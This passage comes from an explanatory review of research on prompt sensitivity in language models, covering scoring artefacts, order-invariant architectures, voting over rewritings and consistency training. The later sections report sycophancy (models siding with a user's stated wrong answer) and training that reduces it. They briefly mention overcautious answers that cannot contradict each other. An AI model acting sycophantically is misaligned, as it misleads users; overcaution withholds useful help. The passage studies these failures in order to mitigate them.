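The smallest model's steady average is therefore almost no evidence that its individual answers were steady. GPT-5's individual answers were steady, but it had nearly mastered the exam, and harder questions leave more room for answers to change.

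*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of rewording the questions themselves. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, describes scenes such as a dog standing in shallow water beside a dropped e-book reader, and asks which to deal with first. The dog is in little danger and the e-reader is at real risk, but models often choose the dog. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of these questions, and 262 rewrites remained after two other models checked that each kept the meaning and all the details. The table shows how often four models chose the person or animal, with four runs per question.

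| Model | Original | Reworded | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero. The first three make a large shift in the average unlikely, but Jev's is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only the rewordings they tested. It also concerns averages, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Even without rewording, each of the first three models gave both answers to between 35% and 38% of the original questions over four identical runs.

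Adding a new idea had a much clearer effect than rewording. Li and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning and inserted a sentence saying that living things should come before property. Across four models, this raised the share of choices for the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points compared with a neutral sentence of the same length.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

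Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. For multiple-choice questions, scoring programs often ignore the model's written answer and compare the probabilities it gives to the option labels as its next token. If the prompt leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the labels' probabilities for the first token are a poor guide to its eventual choice. Other programs search the text for an answer in a fixed format and miss correct answers in any other format.

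Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the format but not the content of the questions. They scored the answers in the usual ways and also had a language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a small model called Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.5 points.)

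The ranking of models also became more stable. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models always finish in the same order. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

They conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their human check supports a narrower conclusion. They took 50 questions from each of six datasets, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had people mark the answers. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

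| Dataset | Model | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | Gemma 2 | 14% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | Gemma 2 | 20% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Gemma 2 | 48% |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |

Across all six, answers switched between right and wrong for 27% of questions. Hua and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, so randomness can explain few of these changes, at least for Gemma 2, which researchers can run on their own machines.

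On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's overall accuracy hardly depended on the template, but about one question in seven switched between right and wrong. Accuracy stayed steady because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. These results settle much of the dispute, since they show that rigid scoring can explain most of the variation in a benchmark score without explaining why individual answers change. A stable average is mainly what a developer needs when choosing between models, but it isn't enough for someone who asks a question once and needs that answer to be stable.

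Scoring may also explain part of Su and colleagues' results, but probably not all of them. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which symbol separated the examples raised its MMLU score by 14 points. When models had to look up an entry in a list of examples, good separators also increased their attention to the relevant tokens. Both findings suggest that a poor separator makes a prompt harder for the model to use.

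### Why different words lead to different answers

A paraphrase gives the network different tokens. Replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" changes most of them, while shifting a picture cyclically or reordering the options in a question only moves the same pieces to new places. The change in the tokens can also be large when the change in meaning is small. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared how far several small edits moved models' internal states. Typing errors usually moved them furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then synonyms. A misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar fragments, whereas a synonym is usually one or two familiar tokens.

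A transformer has no built-in operation that links a request to its reworded version in the way that convolution links shifted copies of a picture. "Cancel" and "end" are interchangeable in some sentences but not in others, and the network has to learn the difference from examples. Developers do supply such examples; Hua and colleagues note that the data for teaching models to follow instructions often present the same task in many templates. However, vision models learn symmetries best for inputs that resemble their training data, and the same is likely to be true of language models. Rewording would then change answers less when the templates are familiar than when they are unusual.

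Some phrasings are also much more common than others. A language model learns by predicting text, so it gets more practice with common wordings and the answers that usually follow them. McCoy and colleagues (2023), cited by Golikov and colleagues, found that the probability of a text strongly influences how well models handle it.

It is still hard to predict which paraphrase will change an answer. Subasic and colleagues sorted the differences between their instructions into six types, such as whether the prompt gives the model a role, and found none that consistently improved agreement between models. Pairs of instructions with more similar meanings also didn't produce more similar grades, but the test was unlikely to detect a connection because all the pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical.

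Wording can also carry real information. Someone who writes "epigastric pain" is more likely to be a doctor than someone who writes "tummy ache", and a good reply to a doctor may differ from a good reply to a patient. Let w be the wording, m its literal meaning and s the kind of person writing. A model that predicts replies perfectly would use

P(reply | w) = Σₛ P(reply | m, s) P(s | w),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of writer. Two wordings with the same m can still give different probabilities for s, and therefore different replies.

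Suppose 90% of people who ask about a medicine in technical terms are clinicians, compared with 20% of those who ask in everyday terms. If 80% of replies to clinicians and 30% of replies to others state an exact dose, the technical question gets an exact dose with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%, and the everyday question with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. Training a model to predict human text therefore rewards some sensitivity to wording, and better prediction would not remove it.

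Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Subasic and colleagues point out that paying attention to such cues may help a model in conversation but makes it a less reliable judge. The capital of France is the same whether a doctor or a patient asks, so a model that changes that answer has made a mistake. When the cue is the user's own opinion, the same process can lead to sycophancy.

### Does the distance between internal states explain it?

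Liu and Chu try to explain sensitivity to wording with a mathematical bound. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of numbers that one layer holds at the last token of each. Let L(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the rest of the network then gives to the correct answer. If the two lists are close together,

L(h₁) − L(h₀) ≈ ∇L(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient ∇L(h₀) records how quickly L changes as each number in the list changes. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the network as a straight line near h₀. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so, approximately,

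|L(h₁) − L(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇L(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If either factor on the right were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give the answer nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu calculated both factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the internal states grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound generally rose from layer to layer. By contrast, a ResNet brought pictures of the same category closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, which makes the models sensitive to wording.

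A small upper bound would explain why a model is stable, but the actual difference can be small even when the bound is large. If the internal state moves in a direction that has no effect on the answer, the dot product is zero no matter how far the state moves. Two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so if the directions were random, the true first-order change would be about a fiftieth of the bound.

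The approximation is also doubtful at a distance of 70, because it is reliable only for small movements. For the function L(h) = −h², the gradient at h = 0 is zero, so the formula predicts no change at any distance, but moving to h = 2 lowers L by 4. Without a limit on the approximation's error, the right-hand side isn't a true upper bound. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

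Their comparison with the ResNet uses two different measures. For pictures, they scaled every list of numbers to length 1 before measuring distances, but the formula for prompts uses the raw distances. If a network doubled every number from one layer to the next, the raw distance between two prompts would double even though their directions stayed the same. To show that a model pushes paraphrases apart, one would also need to compare them with prompts with different meanings, as Wani and colleagues compared shifted pictures with unrelated ones.

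Liu and Chu also report that, within each model family, a higher average bound goes with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But each family contains only two or three models, and with only two models, a straight line always fits perfectly.

For their most direct evidence, they ran one prompt through the model, replaced its internal state at a chosen layer with the state from a paraphrase, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the average difference in log probability between the two prompts from 2.49 to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it at three quarters reduced it to 0.73. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

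The experiment confirms that the internal state carries the effect of the wording, but this is true of any such network because later layers work only with what earlier layers pass on. Copying the complete state at every token would therefore reduce the difference to zero. The amount that remained in the experiment is more informative. If Liu and Chu replaced the state only at the last token, as their formulas suggest, almost 30% of the difference at three-quarters depth still came from the other tokens. The experiment does not explain why training produced different states for the two prompts.

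Even the starting value of 2.49 may exaggerate how often the answer changes. It means that the probability of the correct letter typically differed by a factor of about 12 between two templates. Some templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others stop after the last option. After a template that stops there, a model may well begin with a word such as "The" and name the letter later. The letter's probability as the next token then falls sharply, even if the final answer is the same. Hua and colleagues describe this scoring problem.

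## Can a language model be made exactly invariant to equivalent rewritings?

Some rewritings form a group, although paraphrases do not. Examples are renumbering a graph's nodes, renaming a program's variables, and reordering answer options, the premises of an argument, search results or the solved examples in a prompt. Reordering qualifies only if nothing in the text refers to the old order, as the option "both of the above" does. A model can in principle be made exactly invariant to these rewritings, as it can to quarter turns of a picture.

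Ordinary language models are far from exactly invariant. In *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four models that fill in the blanks of a partly masked text instead of writing from left to right. When they renamed the variables in mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model, LLaDA-8B, rose only slightly, from 28.5% to 30.2%, but its answers went from wrong to right on 9.8% of the problems and from right to wrong on 8.1%.

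They also rotated and reflected Sudoku boards to make eight versions of each. When another model, Dream-7B, had to fill in 32 cells, it solved 99% of the boards in at least one version but only 17% in all eight. Random variation between attempts explains little of this gap. When its choices included some randomness, the model solved 74% of the boards at least once and 55% every time in eight attempts at the same version. With one attempt at each of the eight versions, it solved 99.9% at least once and 17% every time.

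### Why order matters to a transformer

Attention ignores order without position encodings or a mask, and adding either one makes order matter. A causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so if a question lists "Rome" and then "Paris", the tokens of "Paris" can use information from "Rome", but not the reverse. Swapping the options reverses this, which changes the internal vectors for both. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in 2023 that the mask alone lets a network reconstruct the full order of its input.

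In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) removed the mask and the position encodings, separately and together, from a small model, Gemma 2B. They trained each version on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and tested it with the answer options in every order.

| Causal mask | Position encodings | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55.2% | 23.7% |
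| Yes | No | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| No | Yes | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| No | No | 32.1% | 32.1% |

Only the last version is invariant, but it ignores the order of all words, including those within the question, and scores little better than guessing.

Hong and colleagues' models have no causal mask, so their failures on Sudoku are more likely to come from position encodings. Many encodings record only the distance between two tokens. If the board is written out row by row, a cell is 1 place away from its right-hand neighbour and 9 from the cell below. A quarter turn makes horizontal neighbours vertical and vertical neighbours horizontal, so an attention head that respects the symmetry must treat the distances 1 and 9 alike. It must also treat 17 the same way, because the last cell of one row and the first cell of the next are 1 apart, and mirroring the board puts them 17 apart.

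By following all such links, Hong and colleagues prove that a symmetric head can distinguish only three kinds of distance: zero, odd and nonzero even. The board has 161 distances, counting forwards and backwards separately, and standard encodings distinguish far more than three kinds. The theorem covers only a single attention head, so a whole network could still learn the symmetry, although its position encodings do not provide it.

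### What a causal mask rules out

A model could become invariant to the order of its input by sorting it internally, a form of canonicalization. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, study an easier version of this task, in which the network receives a scrambled list and an exact description of how it was scrambled, and has to restore the original.

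A transformer with a causal mask provably cannot restore every scrambled list to its original order. For any weights and any scrambling that moves at least one item, there is a list that the network fails to restore. Suppose the original list was A, B and the input is B, A. The network then has to produce A at the first position, but the vector there depends only on tokens at or before that position, and A comes later. Adding layers does not help, because each layer has the same mask.

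The proof uses a simplified transformer with only attention layers and assumes a particular input format. The missing layers probably make no difference, since they process each token separately and cannot carry information backwards. A more important assumption is that the restored list must appear at positions the input already occupies. Alur and colleagues show that two layers are enough without the mask, or with blank tokens added after the list, where they can draw on every item. A language model that writes out its reasoning after the prompt also creates later positions, and Alur and colleagues conjecture that this is part of why such reasoning helps.

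The theorem therefore doesn't rule out language models that are invariant to order, because sorting is only one way to achieve invariance. If a network processes each item separately and a later token averages the results, the order makes no difference, and no information has to pass from later tokens to earlier ones.

### Building the symmetry into attention

Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer's design, works much like this. It turns an existing language model into one that is invariant to the order of a marked set of items, such as answer options, through four changes:

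1. Remove the ordinary position encodings.
2. Replace the causal mask with one that lets all the tokens of the prompt draw on one another. The tokens of the answer still draw only on the prompt and on earlier parts of the answer.
3. Number the tokens again, but start every item in the set from the same number. If the question takes positions 0 to 5, each option starts at 6.
4. Stop tokens in one item from drawing on tokens in another item of the same set.

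The first two changes remove all information about word order, and the third restores it within each item. Without the fourth, the network could not distinguish the pair of facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from the pair "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because both pairs contain the same words at the same position numbers. With the fourth, "great" can use information from "Paris" in the first pair but only from "London" in the second.

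The proof follows from the formula for attention, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. The weight αᵢⱼ depends on the contents of tokens i and j, their position numbers, and whether the mask allows i to attend to j. When the options change places, each token keeps its position number, and two tokens belong to the same option exactly when they did before. So each token averages the same values with the same weights, and only the order of the terms in the sum changes. The layer's outputs move with their tokens, so the layer is equivariant, as is every later layer. The model produces its answer at a token outside the set of options, and that token does not move, so the answer is invariant.

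This assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but tested them with 32-bit ones, which makes each run slower. At that precision they found no inconsistencies.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B. The third column comes from running the ordinary model on every order of the options and taking a vote.

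| Dataset | Ordinary model, average | Ordinary model, worst case | Vote over all orders | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 86.9% | 81.7% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.3% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 77.5% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 80.3% |

Set-LLM needs only one column because its average and worst-case accuracy are the same. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, it beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases and the vote in 16. The vote needs 24 runs for a question with four options, while Set-LLM needs one. (For CommonsenseQA, which has five options, they tested only 24 of the 120 orders.)

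The model is invariant without any training, but it needs training to give useful answers because the original weights do not suit the new attention pattern. Egressy and Stühmer trained each model on about 10,000 examples of following instructions and then separately on each dataset, which took one to four hours per dataset on a single processor. Models trained on one dataset also did well on the other three, where Set-LLM was the best model in 10 of 12 tests. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how the changes affect long documents or conversation. Someone has to mark which parts of a prompt form a set, and the items cannot be labelled with letters or numbers, since these would impose an order.

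### Training against the worst order

PEARL keeps the ordinary transformer and trains it on difficult orders. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, applied it to the order of solved examples in a prompt. A second, smaller network looks at each training prompt and proposes an order that it expects to increase the language model's error. The language model then trains on that order, and the two networks improve in turn. In outline, the language model's weights θ solve

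min over θ of max over orders of the average loss.

After training, the second network is no longer needed, so PEARL adds nothing to the cost of an answer.

The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B on four kinds of task that were not in its training data. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Solved examples | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst order | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst order |
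|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

PEARL improved both scores, but with four examples the worst order still scored 23.5 points below the average. Part of the decline down the table is expected, because two examples can be ordered in only two ways and four can be ordered in 24. Merely shuffling the examples during training hardly helped, and the worst order of four examples scored 31.8.

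Chen and colleagues write that their approach provides performance guarantees, but they give no bound on how much a new order can reduce the score. The formula would limit the loss on the training prompts if the second network always found the worst order, but that limit would not necessarily hold for other prompts.

Hong and colleagues also found that training on random versions of a problem may not be enough. LLaDA-8B solved 47.7% of Sudoku boards in all eight orientations after ordinary training and 46.0% after training on random orientations. Training on partly solved boards from a step-by-step solution raised the share to 74.8%, and combining this with random orientations raised it to 86.1%.

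### Why more samples cannot replace rewriting

People who can only send prompts to a model can still symmetrize it by sending several versions of the same question and combining the answers. A simpler and more common method is to send one version many times and take a vote. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that voting on one version cannot replace combining answers across several versions.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time for a graph's original numbering, but is right 70% of the time for most other numberings. Taking more samples from the original numbering makes the wrong answer more certain to win a majority vote among the answers.

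To prove the theorem, Tahmasebi and Weber construct two artificial models that behave identically on the original version, where neither favours any answer. On every other version, one model favours answer A and the other favours answer B, so their averages over the orbit favour different answers. A method that queries only the original version cannot distinguish the two models. If they are equally likely, it will fail to find the averaged answer at least half the time, however many samples it takes. The theorem is about recovering the averaged answer, which is not always the correct one.

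### How many rewritings are enough?

Nobody can average over every numbering of a graph with 20 nodes, so Tahmasebi and Weber instead draw m rewritings at random. Let F(g) be the list of scores that the model gives to the possible answers for rewriting g. They measure how far the average over m rewritings is from the average over the whole group, and divide this by how much F varies across the group. With probability at least 1 − δ, this relative error is at most

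(8/3) √(log(|G|/δ) / m).

For a fixed relative error, m therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of rewritings. The same random set works for every model and every way of combining samples.

The bound is still loose at practical sizes. For 20 nodes, a relative error of 0.5 with δ = 0.05 requires about 1,300 rewritings. With 16 rewritings, the formula gives 4.5, which is uninformative because the relative error can never exceed 1. In the experiments, the error was close to 1/√m for every graph size tested, or about 0.25 for 16 rewritings. Ordinary random sampling gives this error for any single model and question, whatever the size of the group. The logarithm appears in the bound because the guarantee covers all models at once.

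Some groups do require at least as many rewritings as the base-2 logarithm of the group's size. Suppose a puzzle has ten premises, and each can take the form "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A". If none of the chosen rewritings changes the seventh premise, they don't reduce the sensitivity of a model that reacts only to the wording of that premise. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that with fewer than ten rewritings, some pattern of sensitivity always remains in full. The group has 2¹⁰ elements, so the base-2 logarithm of its size is ten.

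Averaging a model's outputs over a random sample of rewritings makes it only approximately invariant. Exact invariance can require averaging over every rewriting in the group, which is practical for the 24 orders of four answer options but not for the node orderings of a large graph. It also requires using the model's probabilities directly, since randomly sampled answers vary from run to run.

### What determines the final error

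Approximating the average well does not ensure a correct answer. Tahmasebi and Weber split the error rate into three parts:

error ≤ R + P(Δ ≤ t) + (128 / 9t²) × (log(|G|/δ) / m) × V.

R is the model's error rate after averaging over the whole group. Δ is the top answer's lead over the second in that average, so the middle term is the share of questions on which the lead is at most t. V measures how much the scores vary across rewritings. Only the last term shrinks as the number of rewritings, m, grows.

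If the final answer is wrong, either the full average was wrong or the sampled average gave a different answer from the full one. For a lead of Δ to disappear, the squared error in the scores must be at least Δ²/2. The bound on the relative error limits how often this can happen when the lead is larger than t. Any t can be used, but lowering it to reduce the middle term increases the last term.

### When voting over rewritings helps

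Tahmasebi and Weber compared 16 samples from one version with one sample from each of 16 rewritings. Their four main models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and have public weights. On most tasks, the models received a graph as a list of edges, and each rewriting renumbered the nodes and shuffled the list.

| Task | Model | One pass | 16 samples | 16 rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
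| Count edges, 24 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 81% | 92% |
| Count edges, 16 nodes | Phi-4-mini | 71% | 89% | 99% |
| Count a node's neighbours, 16 nodes | Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 85% | 94% |
| Count a node's neighbours, 24 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| Find the tallest of 11 people | Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 79% | 99% |
| Detect a cycle, 8 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 69% | 65% |
| Detect a cycle, 8 nodes | Phi-4-mini | 68% | 83% | 76% |

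A separate comparison for the first row gave a larger difference, 83% for 16 samples and 100% for 16 rewritings. Using 64 samples raised the first figure only to 89%. Reordering the options in ARC-Challenge, described earlier, gave a smaller gain, from 91.8% for one pass to 94.6% for 16 orders. Using all 24 orders with three passes each raised accuracy only to 94.8%.

Rewriting was significantly better than sampling in 24 of 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, and significantly worse in three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant losses, but all three came from detecting cycles in eight-node graphs, with three different models.

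Qwen2.5-7B wrongly reported a cycle (a closed loop of edges) 62% of the time across all versions of graphs without one. Averaging cannot remove a bias that most versions share, and a majority vote makes it worse. If each pass has an independent 62% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over 15 passes is wrong about 83% of the time.

When Qwen2.5-7B counted edges in graphs with 24 nodes, it got all 16 rewritings right for only 6% of graphs, and a random rewriting right for 38%. But the vote was right for 92%, close to the 93% that the model solved in at least one version. Its wrong counts presumably differed from one another, so the right count could win without a majority. On several other tasks, including counting neighbours, the model also solved most graphs in at least one version, but the vote did no better than a typical single version because too many versions led to the same mistake.

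The results are little evidence of how much the strongest current models would gain from voting, since those models may solve such small problems however they are written. Training on random rewritings can also remove the need for voting. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small transformer to count edges using one standard way of writing each graph. It was always right in that format and 85% right on random rewritings, and voting raised the 85% to 99.5%. When they trained it on random rewritings instead, it became invariant and gained nothing from voting.

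### Equal success without more skill

Invariance on average is possible with a single pass. Hong and colleagues analyse a procedure that picks one version at random, runs the model on it, and translates the answer back. Let p_g be the model's chance of success on version g. Whichever version the user submits, the chance of success is now

p̄ = (1/|G|) Σ p_g,

because a random rewriting of any version is equally likely to be each member of the orbit. The user's choice of version no longer matters, but the average success rate is exactly what it was before.

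For example, suppose a model always solves a Sudoku in two of its eight orientations and never in the other six. With the random procedure, it solves the puzzle 25% of the time from every starting orientation. The worst case improves from 0% to 25%, and the best falls from 100% to 25%. A user who asks twice may now get two different answers to an identical question. Hong and colleagues express this exchange as

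p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_g(1 − p_g) + V,

where V is now the variance of the success rates p_g between versions. The left side is the randomness that a user sees after the procedure. It equals the average randomness the model already had within each version plus the former differences between versions. In the example, the first term on the right is zero and V is 0.1875.

Tests on a Sudoku model with 50 million parameters agreed with this. Its average success rate was 42.9% normally and 42.1% with random orientations. A cell-by-cell vote over eight attempts raised the share of puzzles solved from all eight starting orientations from 7% to 18%, but lowered average success to 39.5%. Such a vote can combine cells from incompatible solutions. Using a program to check the eight attempts and choose among them raised average success to 91.6%. That gain came from recognising a correct solution, which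 is easy to automate for Sudoku but impossible for many other questions.

### What paraphrases lose

Without an exact group, one can still use a language model to reword the question and then vote over the results. Tahmasebi and Weber tried this on their graph descriptions, with a model from a different family doing the rewording.

Only 88% of the rewordings for 12-node graphs and 67% for 24-node graphs preserved the graph, so the researchers discarded the rest. When the model counted edges in 12-node graphs, voting over the remaining rewordings was 9.8 points more accurate than sampling from the original. With 24 nodes, averaging over rewordings gave 87% accuracy, compared with 100% for exact renumberings. When the model reworded the questions itself, it produced near copies of the originals, and voting did not improve accuracy. A paraphraser has to vary the wording enough to change the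 model's errors without changing the question.

Even the 87% depends on discarding faulty rewordings, which was possible because a graph has an exact description to check them against. Most requests in ordinary language have no such description, so rewordings that change the meaning can't be reliably discarded. The error they cause adds to the three parts of the bound, and drawing more paraphrases does not reduce it.

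## Can a language model be trained to ignore wording that should not matter?

Voting over rewritings requires extra computation for every answer. Training requires more computation at the start, but afterwards a single pass per question is enough. The simplest method is data augmentation, which trains the model on several phrasings of each question, just as an image model can be trained on shifted copies of each picture. Consistency training can use questions without known answers, because it rewards the model when its responses to two versions of a question agree.

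### Rewarding agreement

Pres and colleagues describe many such methods with one formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be two related prompts, and y₁ and y₂ the model's answers. A score φ is 0 if the answers fit together as they should and −1 if they don't. Answers to two paraphrases should mean the same, and so should answers to prompts that differ only in the user's opinion. The consistency of a model with weights θ is

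C(θ) = average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

over pairs of prompts and over the answers the model might give. If T(θ) measures how well the model does its ordinary task, developers can combine the two in either of these ways:

- **Hard constraint:** maximise T(θ) among the models with C(θ) = 0.
- **Penalty:** maximise T(θ) + λC(θ).

The constraint allows no conflicting answers, whereas the penalty allows some if avoiding them would reduce performance too much. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts conflicting answers against the model.

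The task term T is necessary because a model that answers "B" to every question is perfectly consistent, like the classifier that always answers "cat". Suppose T is accuracy on four-option questions. A model that is right 90% of the time and contradicts itself on 10% of pairs scores 0.9 − 0.1λ, while the model that always answers "B" scores about 0.25. If λ is above 6.5, training would reward the useless model more. Pres and colleagues also warn of a less obvious version of this problem, in which a model becomes so cautious that its answers can't contradict each other.

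The formula also penalises chance variation between runs. If a model gives the right answer 90% of the time under every wording, and one particular wrong answer otherwise, its answers still differ in 18% of pairs. It could reach C = 0 by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Methods that compare probabilities instead of single answers avoid penalising chance variation.

### Matching answers or internal states

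Sycophancy is a convenient test case because a program can add an opinion to any question without changing the question. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took existing multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each in which the user prefers a wrong answer. One of their examples begins "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They compared two ways of training a model to treat both versions alike.

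The first is answer matching, which Chua and colleagues introduced as bias-augmented consistency training. The original model answers the plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when the prompt includes the opinion. No person has to write or check the answers.

The second, activation matching, compares internal states instead. Let h(t, l) be the list of numbers that layer l holds at token t of the prompt with the opinion, and h₀(t, l) the original model's list at the matching token of the plain question. Training minimises

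average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖².

The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, and it excludes answer tokens. To check that this could work, Irpan and colleagues first took the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on the plain question and copied them into the model while it read the prompt with the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at only one layer gave 65%.

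Neither method has a separate task term, but both use the original weights to fix their targets in advance, so a model that answered "B" to everything would miss most of them. But the targets also include the original model's mistakes.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and how accurate it was on the same kind of question without an opinion. Both were measured on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that was not part of the training data.

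| Model | Avoided wrong answer: before | Answer matching | Activation matching | Accuracy: before | Answer matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

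The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well in the Gemma models but not in Gemini, the strongest model tested, so Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that they work equally well is too broad. Activation matching improved Gemini's resistance to sycophancy by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. Answer matching did better, cutting the share of questions on which Gemini chose the user's wrong answer from 14.0% to 10.8%. Some of those remaining matches are ordinary errors rather than sycophancy. Gemini got 9.7% of the plain questions wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 3% of its answers would match the user's suggestion by coincidence.

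The source of the target answers mattered more than the choice between the two methods. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed users' wrong answers more often than before.

The two methods also change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, answer matching made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved the model's internal states for those prompts further apart.

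### Training on many phrasings

A rewording can change every word of a prompt, unlike an added opinion, which is short and recognisable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) trained Llama 3.2-1B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B on 48 datasets, most of which had several human-written phrasings of each task. It then tested the models on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks and phrasings.

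For each phrasing of an example, ordinary training computes a gradient, which is how much to raise or lower each weight, and then averages the gradients. In the smaller Llama model, at least two of the five phrasings had gradients of opposite sign for 57% of the weights, and averaging shrank the gradients by about a fifth. Gradients with random directions would conflict on 94% of the weights, so the phrasings conflicted less than they would by chance.

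Sadrieh's remedy changes how the gradients from different phrasings are combined. It first discards the smallest fifth of each gradient, or a random fifth in one variant. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and averages only those on the side with the larger total. For example, if three phrasings produce changes of +4, +2 and −3, the positive side is larger (6 against 3), so the method gives +3, whereas a plain average would give +1.

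Sadrieh scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer and calculated the variance of each example's scores across phrasings. In the two small models, the new methods roughly halved this variance, to about 0.06, which still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.24. The methods somewhat reduced the Llama model's accuracy but not the Qwen model's.

The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and suspects that LoRA is the reason. Since model size and training method changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

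The measure also leaves out examples that a model gets wrong under every phrasing, so a model's variance can fall because it now always gets an example wrong that it used to get wrong only under some phrasings. Sadrieh looked at six examples on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially erratic. A model trained with the new method gave the same answer under every phrasing on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

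Training on all the phrasings shuffled together raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on one phrasing, but it didn't reliably reduce the variance. A standard consistency penalty, which grows with the difference between the model's output probabilities under different phrasings, had mixed results. In the two Llama models, it produced the most similar probabilities of any method on new examples of the training tasks, but not on unfamiliar tasks and phrasings. It still gave the best scores of any method for Llama 3.1-8B, but the highest variance for both Qwen models.

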